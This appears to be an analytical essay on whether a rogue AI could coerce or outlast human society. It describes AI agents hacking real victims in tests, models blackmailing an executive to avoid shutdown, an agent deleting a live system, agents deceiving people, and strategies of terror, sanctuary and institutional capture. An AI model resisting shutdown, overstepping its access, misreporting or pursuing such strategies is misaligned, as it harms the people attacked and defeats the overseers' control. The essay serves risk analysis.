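The tests that led to the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents all told agents to hack something, mostly without the safeguards that released models have. The agents targeted real victims to finish an exercise, and the companies could switch them off once they knew what was happening. By the definition used here, the agents were at most briefly rogue. The incidents are stronger evidence that detection can be slow. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents, and Anthropic didn't find a January break-in until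 August. An AI trying to stay hidden would presumably have taken longer to find.

### Attacks directed by people

In other cases, people chose the goal. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The attackers broke the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decisions in each campaign. Claude exaggerated its findings and reported login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the victims.

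Humans did little of the work, but they chose the victims and decided what to do with the stolen information. Defenders could stop the campaign because the group depended on accounts that Anthropic could close. A rogue AI running on its own hardware would not have that weakness, but it would have to make the decisions that humans made in this campaign.

The NCSC reported a marked rise after September 2026 in attacks that link AI models to ordinary hacking tools, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Some of these attacks took services down. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no new powers from the tools, but their attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

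At the end of November, someone attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not named the attackers or the tools, so his judgement is preliminary. There is no public evidence that an AI system acted on its own.

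### Speed, intensity and control

Breaking into networks works as a strategy only if it harms the other side more than it will tolerate, and there are reasons to doubt that hacking does this well, even for governments.

*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), an influential paper by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, describes hacking as a form of subversion, in which an attacker secretly turns the victim's own systems against it. The attacker therefore depends on staying hidden inside machines that someone else designed and can change at any time. This limits the speed of an operation, the intensity of its effects and the attacker's control over them. Improving any one of these tends to make the others worse. An attacker in a hurry learns less about the target and makes more mistakes, while a more damaging attack is more likely to be discovered or to spread beyond its intended target.

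Russia's operations against Ukraine are his main evidence. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, after months of preparation inside the power companies' networks. Engineers restored the supply by hand within about six hours. The NotPetya attack of 2017 was far more destructive. It spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers across the country within hours. Its makers could not contain it, and it also damaged companies around the world, including some in Russia.

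AI clearly makes cyber operations faster. GPT-6.2 Astra, working alone, got through a hardened network in about 15 hours. Earlier operations were slow in large part because skilled people were scarce, and an AI that can run many copies of itself is less limited by that. But it can't speed up every step. An intruder in a power station may have to wait weeks for an engineer to connect a laptop, or to see how the plant behaves under heavy load.

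AI could intensify attacks mainly by increasing the number of victims. An AI can attack a thousand organisations for roughly a thousand times the price of attacking one, which would be $168,000 at the Zero Energy median. Nothing in the tests suggests that it can do much more harm to each organisation than a skilled human team could. Using the same method on more networks also makes it harder to keep secret, because more defenders have a chance to spot it and share the details.

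Poor control seems to be the main weakness of AI attackers. Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company, Mythos 5 spread a package to systems unconnected with its exercise, and the agent in AISI's test tried to recruit strangers in public. Better models may make fewer such errors. Anthropic found that two newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30 per cent of runs in a simulated version of the task, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. But these rates measure willingness to do harm, and a model could choose its targets more carefully without becoming less willing to attack them.

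A rogue AI might also need less control than a government does, because it has no cities to lose to retaliation and no companies of its own to protect. But it would depend on working data centres, electricity and payment systems, and something like NotPetya could wipe the computers its copies were using. So AI seems to ease the part of Maschmeyer's trade-off that comes from scarce expert labour, but to do much less to reduce the attacker's dependence on secrecy and on other people's machines. Nobody has tested this over a long covert operation. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

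### Attackers against defenders

Defenders can use AI too, which may offset the attacker's gains. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that hacking favours the defender and nine that it favours the attacker, then considered how AI might change each. He concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI will favour, because it will strengthen some arguments, weaken others and leave some unchanged. He calls his individual assessments preliminary. The table groups all eighteen arguments. Its right-hand column is an inference from the events of 2026 that assumes the attacker is a rogue AI, and is not Lohn's assessment.

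| Argument | Favours | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks take time, attackers must get through every defence, and defenders outnumber them | Defence | Weaker, because copies are cheap and work quickly |
| Defenders design their networks, can watch them, can add resources and can recover | Defence | Stronger where defenders use AI as well, little changed where nobody is watching |
| Attackers risk escalation and lack legitimacy | Defence | Mixed: a rogue AI has no territory to strike, but it cannot buy or hire openly |
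| Attackers need only one success, targets are easy to find, and attackers choose the victim, the moment and the goal | Offence | Stronger, because each attempt costs so little |
| Defenders need their systems to stay reliable and have more bureaucracy | Offence | Stronger, unless defenders approve repairs much faster |
| Defenders have weaknesses that recur across organisations or lie in systems they share | Offence | Depends on who finds the flaw first |

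Much depends on the last two rows. The companies that build the best models can let software makers use them to find and repair flaws before anyone else has comparable tools. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an organisation that installs repairs within days gets most of the benefit, but one that takes a year is worse off than before, because by then a rogue AI could find the same flaw with a downloaded model. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old systems they cannot repair.

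Defenders lose their head start if the rogue AI is itself a frontier model, whether stolen or escaped. They would probably still have many more copies of comparable models, but a hospital or water company with an unpatched server might not be running any of them, and the attacker can choose its targets. AI may therefore widen the gap between well-defended and badly defended organisations more than it shifts the overall balance between attackers and defenders, which would favour an asymmetric strategy.

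### From break-in to political effect

Doing lasting damage to a network is harder than getting into it, and changing what a government does is harder still. When the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was attacked, for example, it took a range of services offline as a precaution, and several were still down two days after it detected the attack. Pensions and benefits still went out as normal, according to *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). Pylas also mentions British meat suppliers whose fridges warmed up overnight because of attacks on software that supermarkets use across Europe. Nobody has said that AI was involved, but the case shows that an attack on ordinary business software can affect physical equipment, although a supplier can replace spoiled meat in days.

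To do lasting damage, an attacker usually has to make a machine destroy itself, as Stuxnet did with Iran's centrifuges. The attacker has to know the particular machine and get past safety equipment that may not be connected to any network. Mythos Preview succeeded three times on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial attack of seven steps, but no engineers were trying to stop it. A real power station would be harder to attack, and a blackout lasting months would require damaging equipment at many sites at once that manufacturers cannot replace quickly. As Lohn notes, many scholars argue that the effects of cyberattacks have so far been small and reversible, and hacking played only a limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But in November the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-powered malware would be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

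Achieving a political effect is harder still because, as Mack argued, losses have to keep accumulating before they divide the stronger side. An AI would have to break things faster than people could repair them for months, while defenders learned about its methods from every attack and had more reason to spend money on stopping it. The DWP attack had a unifying effect, at least at first. Within days Burnham had ordered an investigation and a review of cyber defences across government, and announced a cabinet committee on AI. Unlike the French in Algeria, the British government could not have ended the trouble by giving way, because nobody had made any demands.

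## Could an AI coerce a population with threats or terror?

An attacker that makes demands is using coercion, which means threatening harm that the victim can avoid by giving in. The economist Thomas Schelling contrasted coercion with brute force in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Unlike a burglar, who takes the money himself, a blackmailer needs the victim to hand it over, so he depends on what the victim believes.

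Schelling argued that a threat works only if the victim believes both that the attacker will carry it out and that complying will prevent the harm. Nobody has a reason to pay a kidnapper they expect to kill the hostage anyway. Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop the victim from doing something, from compellence, which aims to make the victim act. Compellence is usually harder. A government can leave an AI alone without announcing anything and later claim that it never meant to attack, but if the AI demands a data centre, the government has to hand one over publicly.

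A rogue AI could meet the first condition by doing some harm, such as shutting down a network at a time it had announced, which would also prove that the message didn't come from a hoaxer. The second is harder to meet. The AI can't prove that it has deleted a stolen file, and the copy that makes a promise may be unable to bind the AI's other copies. Human extortionists have much the same problem, yet Colonial Pipeline still paid. Criminals who plan to extort many victims have reason to keep their word, because future victims may hear if they break it. An AI could build a reputation in the same way, signing its messages with a cryptographic key so that victims knew they came from the same sender.

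### Five strategies of terrorism

Terrorism is one way for a weak group to make its threats believable. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), call it a form of costly signalling. Anyone can claim to be strong and determined, so people discount the claim and look for actions that a bluffer would be unable or unwilling to take. They argue that if al-Qaida had warned on 10 September 2001 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, the warning would have had much less effect than the attacks did.

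A suicide bomber shows commitment by dying, but an AI that can copy itself loses only some rented computer time when it sacrifices one copy. To show resolve, it would have to give up something scarcer, such as a hiding place or a software flaw that defenders would repair after the first attack. It could therefore prove its ability to do harm more easily than its resolve to keep attacking.

Kydd and Walter identify five terrorist strategies. Some aim to persuade the enemy government, and others aim to persuade the terrorists' constituency, the people they claim to represent or want to control. A rogue AI would start without supporters, so some strategies would suit it better than others.

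Attrition would probably suit an AI best. In this strategy, terrorists keep hurting the enemy until it decides that its policy isn't worth the harm, as Greeks in Cyprus, Jews in Palestine and Arabs in Aden did to Britain. Kydd and Walter cite the political scientist Robert Pape, who found that target governments made substantial concessions soon after half of the suicide campaigns of 1980–2003. The odds of success depend on how much the government cares about the issue, how freely it can retaliate and how much harm it can tolerate. The United States had little at stake in Lebanon and left after a bombing killed 241 people at its marine barracks in 1983, but it invaded Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001.

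An AI would need some way to do harm repeatedly, most likely by attacking infrastructure, and a demand so small that a government would rather grant it than fight. The government would find it hard to retaliate against scattered copies. But deleting a program kills nobody and makes no martyrs, so a government would hold back mainly to avoid damaging its own computers and economy. Most governments would also see a hostile AI's freedom to operate as a vital issue, closer to the September 2001 attacks than to Lebanon.

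In a campaign of intimidation, terrorists punish people who disobey them, to show that the government can't protect anyone. The Taliban beheaded the principal of a girls' school in Afghanistan to deter others from educating girls. An AI could intimidate people without supporters, but it would have to know who had disobeyed and be able to hurt them. Copies of the AI could read stolen messages around the clock and identify the few people who mattered most to its survival, such as investigators and data-centre engineers. Physical violence would require accomplices or machines, but the AI could expose people's secrets by itself. Kydd and Walter recommend giving election workers, rural police and other visible public servants the same kind of protection that prosecutors of organised crime already have.

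Provocation makes much less sense for an attacker without a constituency. Terrorists use it to goad a government into retaliating indiscriminately, so that moderates on the terrorists' own side turn against the government. The Spanish government's repression of the Basque community in response to attacks by the separatist group ETA turned many Basques against it. A government hunting a rogue AI might well overreact too, for instance by shutting down cloud services that hospitals and shops rely on. Its citizens would be angry but would have no obvious reason to side with the AI. The AI would gain mainly from the losses the government inflicted on itself, which would help a campaign of attrition.

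Spoiling means wrecking a peace process by making the enemy distrust the moderates it is negotiating with. In 1979 Iranian radicals seized 52 Americans in Tehran three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister had met the American national security adviser. According to Kydd and Walter, spoiling works best when the moderates look strong enough to have prevented the attack, because they then seem to have allowed it.

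A rogue AI might spoil an agreement between two groups of humans, even though it has no moderates on its own side. Suppose two countries had agreed to limit AI development, and a system built in one of them attacked the other. The attacked country would wonder whether its partner had ordered or allowed the attack, and it would be more suspicious if it thought the partner had tight control over its domestic companies. The AI wouldn't need supporters or a demand, but the plan would fail if investigators soon established what had happened.

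Outbidding is the least useful of the five to an AI. In outbidding, rival groups such as Hamas and Fatah compete for the support of the same population, and one uses violence to prove it is more committed. An AI would gain from this only if it acquired human followers who could choose between it and a rival.

### Will AI models make threats?

The simplest form of intimidation is a threat against one person, and researchers have tested whether AI models will make one. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The model learned that the company was about to replace it and that the man responsible was having an affair. In the version described in VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*, the model tells an executive called Kyle Johnson that the board and others will receive details of his affair if the shutdown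 goes ahead. The message ends, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

Johnson had good reason to believe the threat, because the model had the evidence and could send it, but less reason to trust the promise, because the model would still have the evidence and could threaten him again.

Anthropic ran tests of this kind on 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that could have saved the executive's life.

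*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, compares it with earlier attempts to teach apes language, whose researchers assumed they would know language when they saw it. It argues that many scheming studies use elaborate fiction that seems designed to draw out unethical behaviour, and then report that behaviour as evidence of scheming. Anthropic had already conceded part of this, saying that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real deployments usually offer other options.

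Anthropic's later research gives the critics some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI character to behave, probably because of the science fiction in its training data. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This is a good reason not to read the 96 per cent as a measure of a settled desire to survive. But a real Kyle Johnson would receive the same email whether or not the model was playing a part.

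Newer models from some companies have stopped using blackmail, at least in this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. However, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

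In 2026, independent researchers repeated the experiment with 22 models from nine developers, running each version 100 times, and published the results as *From 8B to Frontier*. The table gives the share of runs that ended in blackmail.

| Model | Anthropic's tests, 2025 | Independent tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 91% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | – |
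| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0% |

One reader of the results suspected that the newest Claude and GPT models scored so well because they recognised the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored zero, did identify the scenario as a test in its responses. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave differently elsewhere, so the zeros are weaker evidence of how these models would act outside tests. They still show that training can change this behaviour, because Claude Opus 4 presumably had the same chance to notice that the scenario was fictional and still resorted to blackmail.

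The results for open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro are the most relevant to a rogue AI. An explicit instruction to protect human safety cut that model's blackmail rate from 99 to 64 per cent, but a rogue AI would have no operator to give it that instruction. A model also doesn't seem to need to be large to make threats skilfully. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, impersonated an employee and hinted at the affair without stating a threat, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B stated the threat explicitly.

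There is also a minor real case. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting program, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. By Schelling's standards this was poor coercion, because the agent did the damage first and the maintainer could no longer prevent it by giving in.

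Blackmail that works on one executive would be hard to extend to a population, because each victim must have a damaging secret and control something the AI wants. The blackmail also becomes harder to keep secret as the number of victims grows. If each of 100 victims independently had a 5 per cent chance of going to the police, the chance that none did would be about 0.6 per cent. An AI could still get useful help by blackmailing a few carefully chosen people, such as the manager of a data centre, but that would not terrorise a country.

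### Threats of mass harm

To coerce a whole society, an AI would probably need to threaten something much worse than embarrassment. For example, it might demonstrate a biological weapon, then threaten to release it if governments tried to shut the AI down. This would be deterrence, the easier kind of coercion, because people would only have to leave the AI alone.

The threat would still be difficult to use. A demonstration that killed people might start the war it was meant to prevent, much as al-Qaida's attacks did, and one that harmed nobody might not convince anyone. If governments backed down, they would have to trust the AI indefinitely not to use the weapon. They would also have reason to doubt the threat, because an AI that relies on people to run power stations and make processors would probably destroy itself by carrying it out. The threat would be most believable when the AI was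 about to lose anyway, which gives governments an incentive to act before it has a weapon and to be very careful if it already has one.

A contagious disease is also impossible to aim. Hendrycks and colleagues report that half of all Europeans and a quarter of Americans caught the omicron variant of COVID-19 within 100 days of its detection. An AI could not use such a disease to punish one government while sparing another that had complied, so it would have to bargain with every country at once.

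All of this assumes that the AI could get such a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and expect AI assistants to multiply that number. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system, which then generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. But these were computer designs, and producing a weapon also takes laboratory work.

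In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with that work. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, some with AI models and the others with only the internet. In the AI group 5.2 per cent completed the tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, or about four people and five if the groups were roughly equal in size. The trial gives no sign that AI helped novices finish, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a real effect. The models dated from mid-2025 and were well behind the best of late 2026. A rogue AI would also have more reason to seek out a trained scientist than a novice.

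Assessments that find little danger often rely on the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this reliance creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry of building a bomb, and argue that language models can describe the elements of such success in words. But one man's success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. More than 90% of the novices in the trial failed, with or without AI, which suggests that written advice was not enough for most of them. Better models could change that by diagnosing mistakes as they happen.

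Anthropic's own findings focus more on skilled users. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model, said that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. The company still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic does not make protein design and other research biology generally available in its most capable model. Axios also reports that a team at RAND, an American research institute, has been studying whether AI agents reduce the expertise needed to make a biological weapon. Restrictions on customers could slow down a terrorist who rents a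 model, but they would not affect a model that had escaped with its abilities intact.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers three ways AI might help to wipe out humanity: nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate damage to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to do this on its own, but that it could still cause considerable devastation if it had that aim, enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by the study's lead author, argues that killing everyone would not be that easy.

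A rogue AI would already be making its own decisions, and it might be able to hack into some critical systems. To cause human extinction, it would also have to keep its computers running after the people who maintain them had died. Coercion requires much less, because a credible threat to kill a million people might be enough to change a government's policy. Coercion could therefore be a danger even if extinction is hard to cause. An AI that wanted everyone dead would have nothing to bargain over, and would do better to stay quiet until it was ready to act.

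Of RAND's three routes, a pathogen looks like the one a weak side could most plausibly possess and threaten to use itself. Nuclear weapons belong to states, so an AI would have to seize them or trick a government into using them.

RAND's Viral Uplift exercises explored how governments might respond to a biological threat. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and other specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI had helped to create, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The participants' recommendations depended on whether they saw AI as a game changer or merely a force multiplier, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to pursue particular groups. They also had to judge when to escalate, and how much scientific and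 commercial progress to give up for security.

The exercises concerned misuse by people and assumed the weapon already existed, so they are not evidence that a rogue AI could make one. They do suggest that a real demonstration would be confusing. Officials would first have to work out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and an AI that claimed responsibility would have to prove it while hoaxers made the same claim. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Earlier detection would give a government more time to contain an outbreak and limit the damage, which would make the threat less useful to a coercer.

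## Could an AI get people, institutions and machines to act for it?

The fourth of the six requirements is people or machines to act in the physical world. A rogue AI would lack the supporters guerrillas rely on, but it would still need some physical tasks done, such as collecting a parcel or replacing a failed processor. It might get this help by persuading, paying or tricking people, winning a government's protection, gaining influence inside an organisation that already uses it, or taking over robots.

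### Persuasion

AI models are already better than skilled people at changing minds in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in a typed conversation, which usually lasted about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead.

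The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The best debaters could win £1,000. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The professional canvassers, who worked for a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

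| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | – | about 13 points |

Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

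Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing when their partner made things up. A rogue AI that didn't care about the truth would therefore lose little by lying, at least with strangers who had no time to check.

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p.

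These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

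Giving 21p to a respected charity is very different from joining a dangerous cause. The money was a bonus, the gift was legal, and the donor had nothing more to do. Someone who helped a rogue AI might go to prison, would have to lie to friends and family, and would need to be just as willing six months later. The participants had also signed up for paid research, whereas a recruiter has to find people who will listen. Friends and relatives could argue against joining, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener knows and trusts.

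An AI could hold a million conversations to find a few people who were already sympathetic, so it wouldn't need to convince the average person. Suppose that one person in 100,000 agreed to break the law for it, and one in 1,000 reported the approach to the police. The AI would gain ten helpers, and the police would receive a thousand reports. Both rates are invented, but an AI that searched widely for rare recruits would probably create many more witnesses than helpers.

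Persuasion looks more useful for weakening the other side's will, which Mack thought decided asymmetric wars. If a government had to shut down cloud services to hunt a rogue AI, people would argue about whether the disruption was worth it. An AI could join thousands of those arguments at once, and make its case again as the effects faded. A lasting shift of two points could matter in a close vote. The AI would still have to reach voters through platforms that can block its accounts, and its opponents could use persuasive models too.

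### Hired and deceived helpers

Paying people is simpler than converting them, and AI agents can already hire people online. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, workers list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job.

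*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) notes that security planners usually assume an attacker has to find accomplices through criminal forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts, which is slow and limits the size of an operation. An agent that can hire workers through a software interface avoids much of that effort.

Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that the site RentAHuman claimed more than 70,000 registered workers, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One job, collecting a package from a post office for $40, attracted 30 applicants and still wasn't done. A reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. The company has since joined the start-up programme of the American investor Y Combinator. Its profile there mentions live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat, though this is the company's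 own claim. It is running the projects to learn how agents cope with hiring, spending and failure. They show that agents can give people legal work, but not that people would knowingly take part in an attack.

An agent can also get help by lying about what it is or what it wants. Bollinger and colleagues describe CRUX, a project in which researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions told an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. It invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs. Deception doesn't always work. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured using fake identities rejected its code.

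Helpers who don't know the purpose of their work are safer for an AI than willing accomplices. An AI could split a job into small tasks that hide its purpose, as the GTG-1002 hackers did with the work they gave Claude. A courier who knows only one address can't reveal much. But this method suits small errands better than skilled or prolonged work. An engineer who maintains a hidden data centre will eventually wonder who owns it, and an armed guard will want to know who might attack it.

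Human helpers can also betray an AI in ways that copies of it ordinarily can't. A helper might take the money and do nothing, fake a photograph of the finished work, or sell the story to a newspaper. If the police caught him, they could offer a shorter sentence in return for his messages and payment records, then have him keep working while they watched. A government could also promise informers more than the AI was paying. Guerrillas have some protection against betrayal because their supporters often share their cause, live among them and fear punishment for informing. An AI could threaten its helpers too, but that would give them another reason to seek police protection.

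Hired help therefore seems realistic for occasional tasks but much less so for a campaign that lasts years. But a single helper with the right skills could be enough for one devastating attack. A scientist who shared the AI's aim would also be much harder to turn against it than one working for money.

### Turning people against each other

Instead of recruiting individuals, an AI could seek protection from a government that wanted its help. For example, a rogue AI running on servers in one of two rival countries could offer to help its host break codes or design weapons. If the rival demanded that the host shut the AI down, the host would have to consider whether it would be giving up an advantage, and whether the rival secretly wanted the AI for itself. If the host refused, the AI would gain a refuge with reliable electricity, guarded by the host's army. The host would then be a "sympathetic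 neighbour", one of the forms of sanctuary that Arreguín-Toft thought guerrillas needed.

The same approach could divide a single country. An AI that was useful to one political party, industry or region would give that group a reason to defend it, and calls to switch it off would start to look partisan. The AI might also try to make one state's actions look like another's, although this would work only in a crisis, when officials had little time to check.

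Some writers on AI safety forums conclude that humanity would never act as one side in such a conflict. They argue that a system gathering power would have a respectable explanation for each step and would be doing something valuable for somebody, so people who were 90 per cent sure it was hostile would hesitate to act for fear of looking foolish. Humanity also has no common government to make the decision, so some countries or companies would oppose the AI while others would trade with it or not be paying attention. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed they were in a fight, and by the time most people did, the AI could be too well established to remove.

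The first half of this argument is persuasive and doesn't require a brilliant AI. OpenAI took a week to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though it had far better records than a foreign government would. Countries also disagree about threats that are much easier to understand.

The second half assumes that the AI could manage its alliances for years, keep its stories consistent and anticipate how rival governments would react, and nobody has shown that a system can do this. Bollinger and colleagues report that in early 2026 agents could complete well-defined software tasks that take an expert more than four hours, and that this length was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, agents would reach tasks that take an expert a working year, or about 2,000 hours, after nine doublings, which is roughly five years. Newer models have gone well beyond four hours,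 so it may happen sooner. But programmers can usually test whether software works, while a diplomatic plan depends on people who change their behaviour once they become suspicious.

AI systems have shown some signs of persistence. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, including one in which a model kept up a deception for months. But maintaining a lie is easier than planning a campaign, because the model only has to stay consistent with what it has already said.

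An AI might also divide its opponents without a long-range plan. It could offer its services to anyone who would protect it and move on when an arrangement failed, as many weak movements have done to find sponsors. The AI would then depend on its host, which could copy its weights, restrict its network access or hand it over in a deal with a rival. An AI strong enough to win quickly would have little reason to accept those risks, so the forum argument applies mainly to systems that can plan for years but are too weak to succeed without allies.

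### Influence from inside institutions

An AI may not have to find a protector if an organisation has already chosen to use it. Bollinger and colleagues call one version of this "institutional compromise", in which an organisation gives an agent access to powerful systems, such as military supplies, hospitals or an energy grid, and the agent exploits or mishandles that access, causing significant harm.

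In their hypothetical example, a defence ministry under political pressure quickly installs an AI system to manage its supply chains. The system pursues its efficiency targets aggressively, reroutes supplies according to its own assessment of threats and makes purchases that commanders didn't intend. When officials question it, it gives explanations that satisfy them but hide how much it is deciding by itself. Over six months, the ministry reorganises its work around the system, until overriding it would disrupt operations. The ministry discovers the problem only when fighting starts and forward units run short of supplies.

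The system in this story causes harm as a side effect of trying to do its job. A hostile AI in the same position would have much of the support a guerrilla gets from a friendly population. The ministry would pay for its compute, protect its hardware and order staff to carry out its decisions. Metz describes how Maoist insurgents gained influence by joining united fronts, but the AI would already be part of the ministry.

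Bollinger and colleagues regard institutional compromise as a nearer danger than an escaped agent because they believe today's AI systems already have the abilities it requires. They cite a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned a routine bug, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient fix. The service was down for 13 hours. They also cite the Observatory's finding that monthly incidents rose almost fivefold over its six months of data, although some of the rise could reflect more people using agents and sharing what happened.

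This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one they make. The coding agent's mistake was obvious within hours, but the ministry's system has to make mistakes that pass inspection for half a year. The Observatory's transcripts show models deceiving individual users, who usually have less time and fewer records than a ministry's auditors. Bollinger and colleagues provide better support. From interviews with 14 specialists and their other research, they conclude that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, lose track of what it has done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Their account of how oversight weakens is plausible, though they did not measure how often this happens.

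An AI that gained power in this way would also have a weakness that guerrillas in a forest do not, because its hosts would know where it was. They could shut it down if they became convinced that it was dangerous and were willing to bear the disruption. That disruption would be greater if the AI did more of an organisation's work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from single organisations to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn less and have less to spend. A state that lived on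 taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens than one that taxed their wages.

Competition drives the process in this account. A company that insists on human supervision loses customers to one that doesn't, and the winners use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next step easier. People might stay comfortable while losing their say over what the economy produces, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems made more profitable use of them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if no AI sought power and each system did what its designers intended. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

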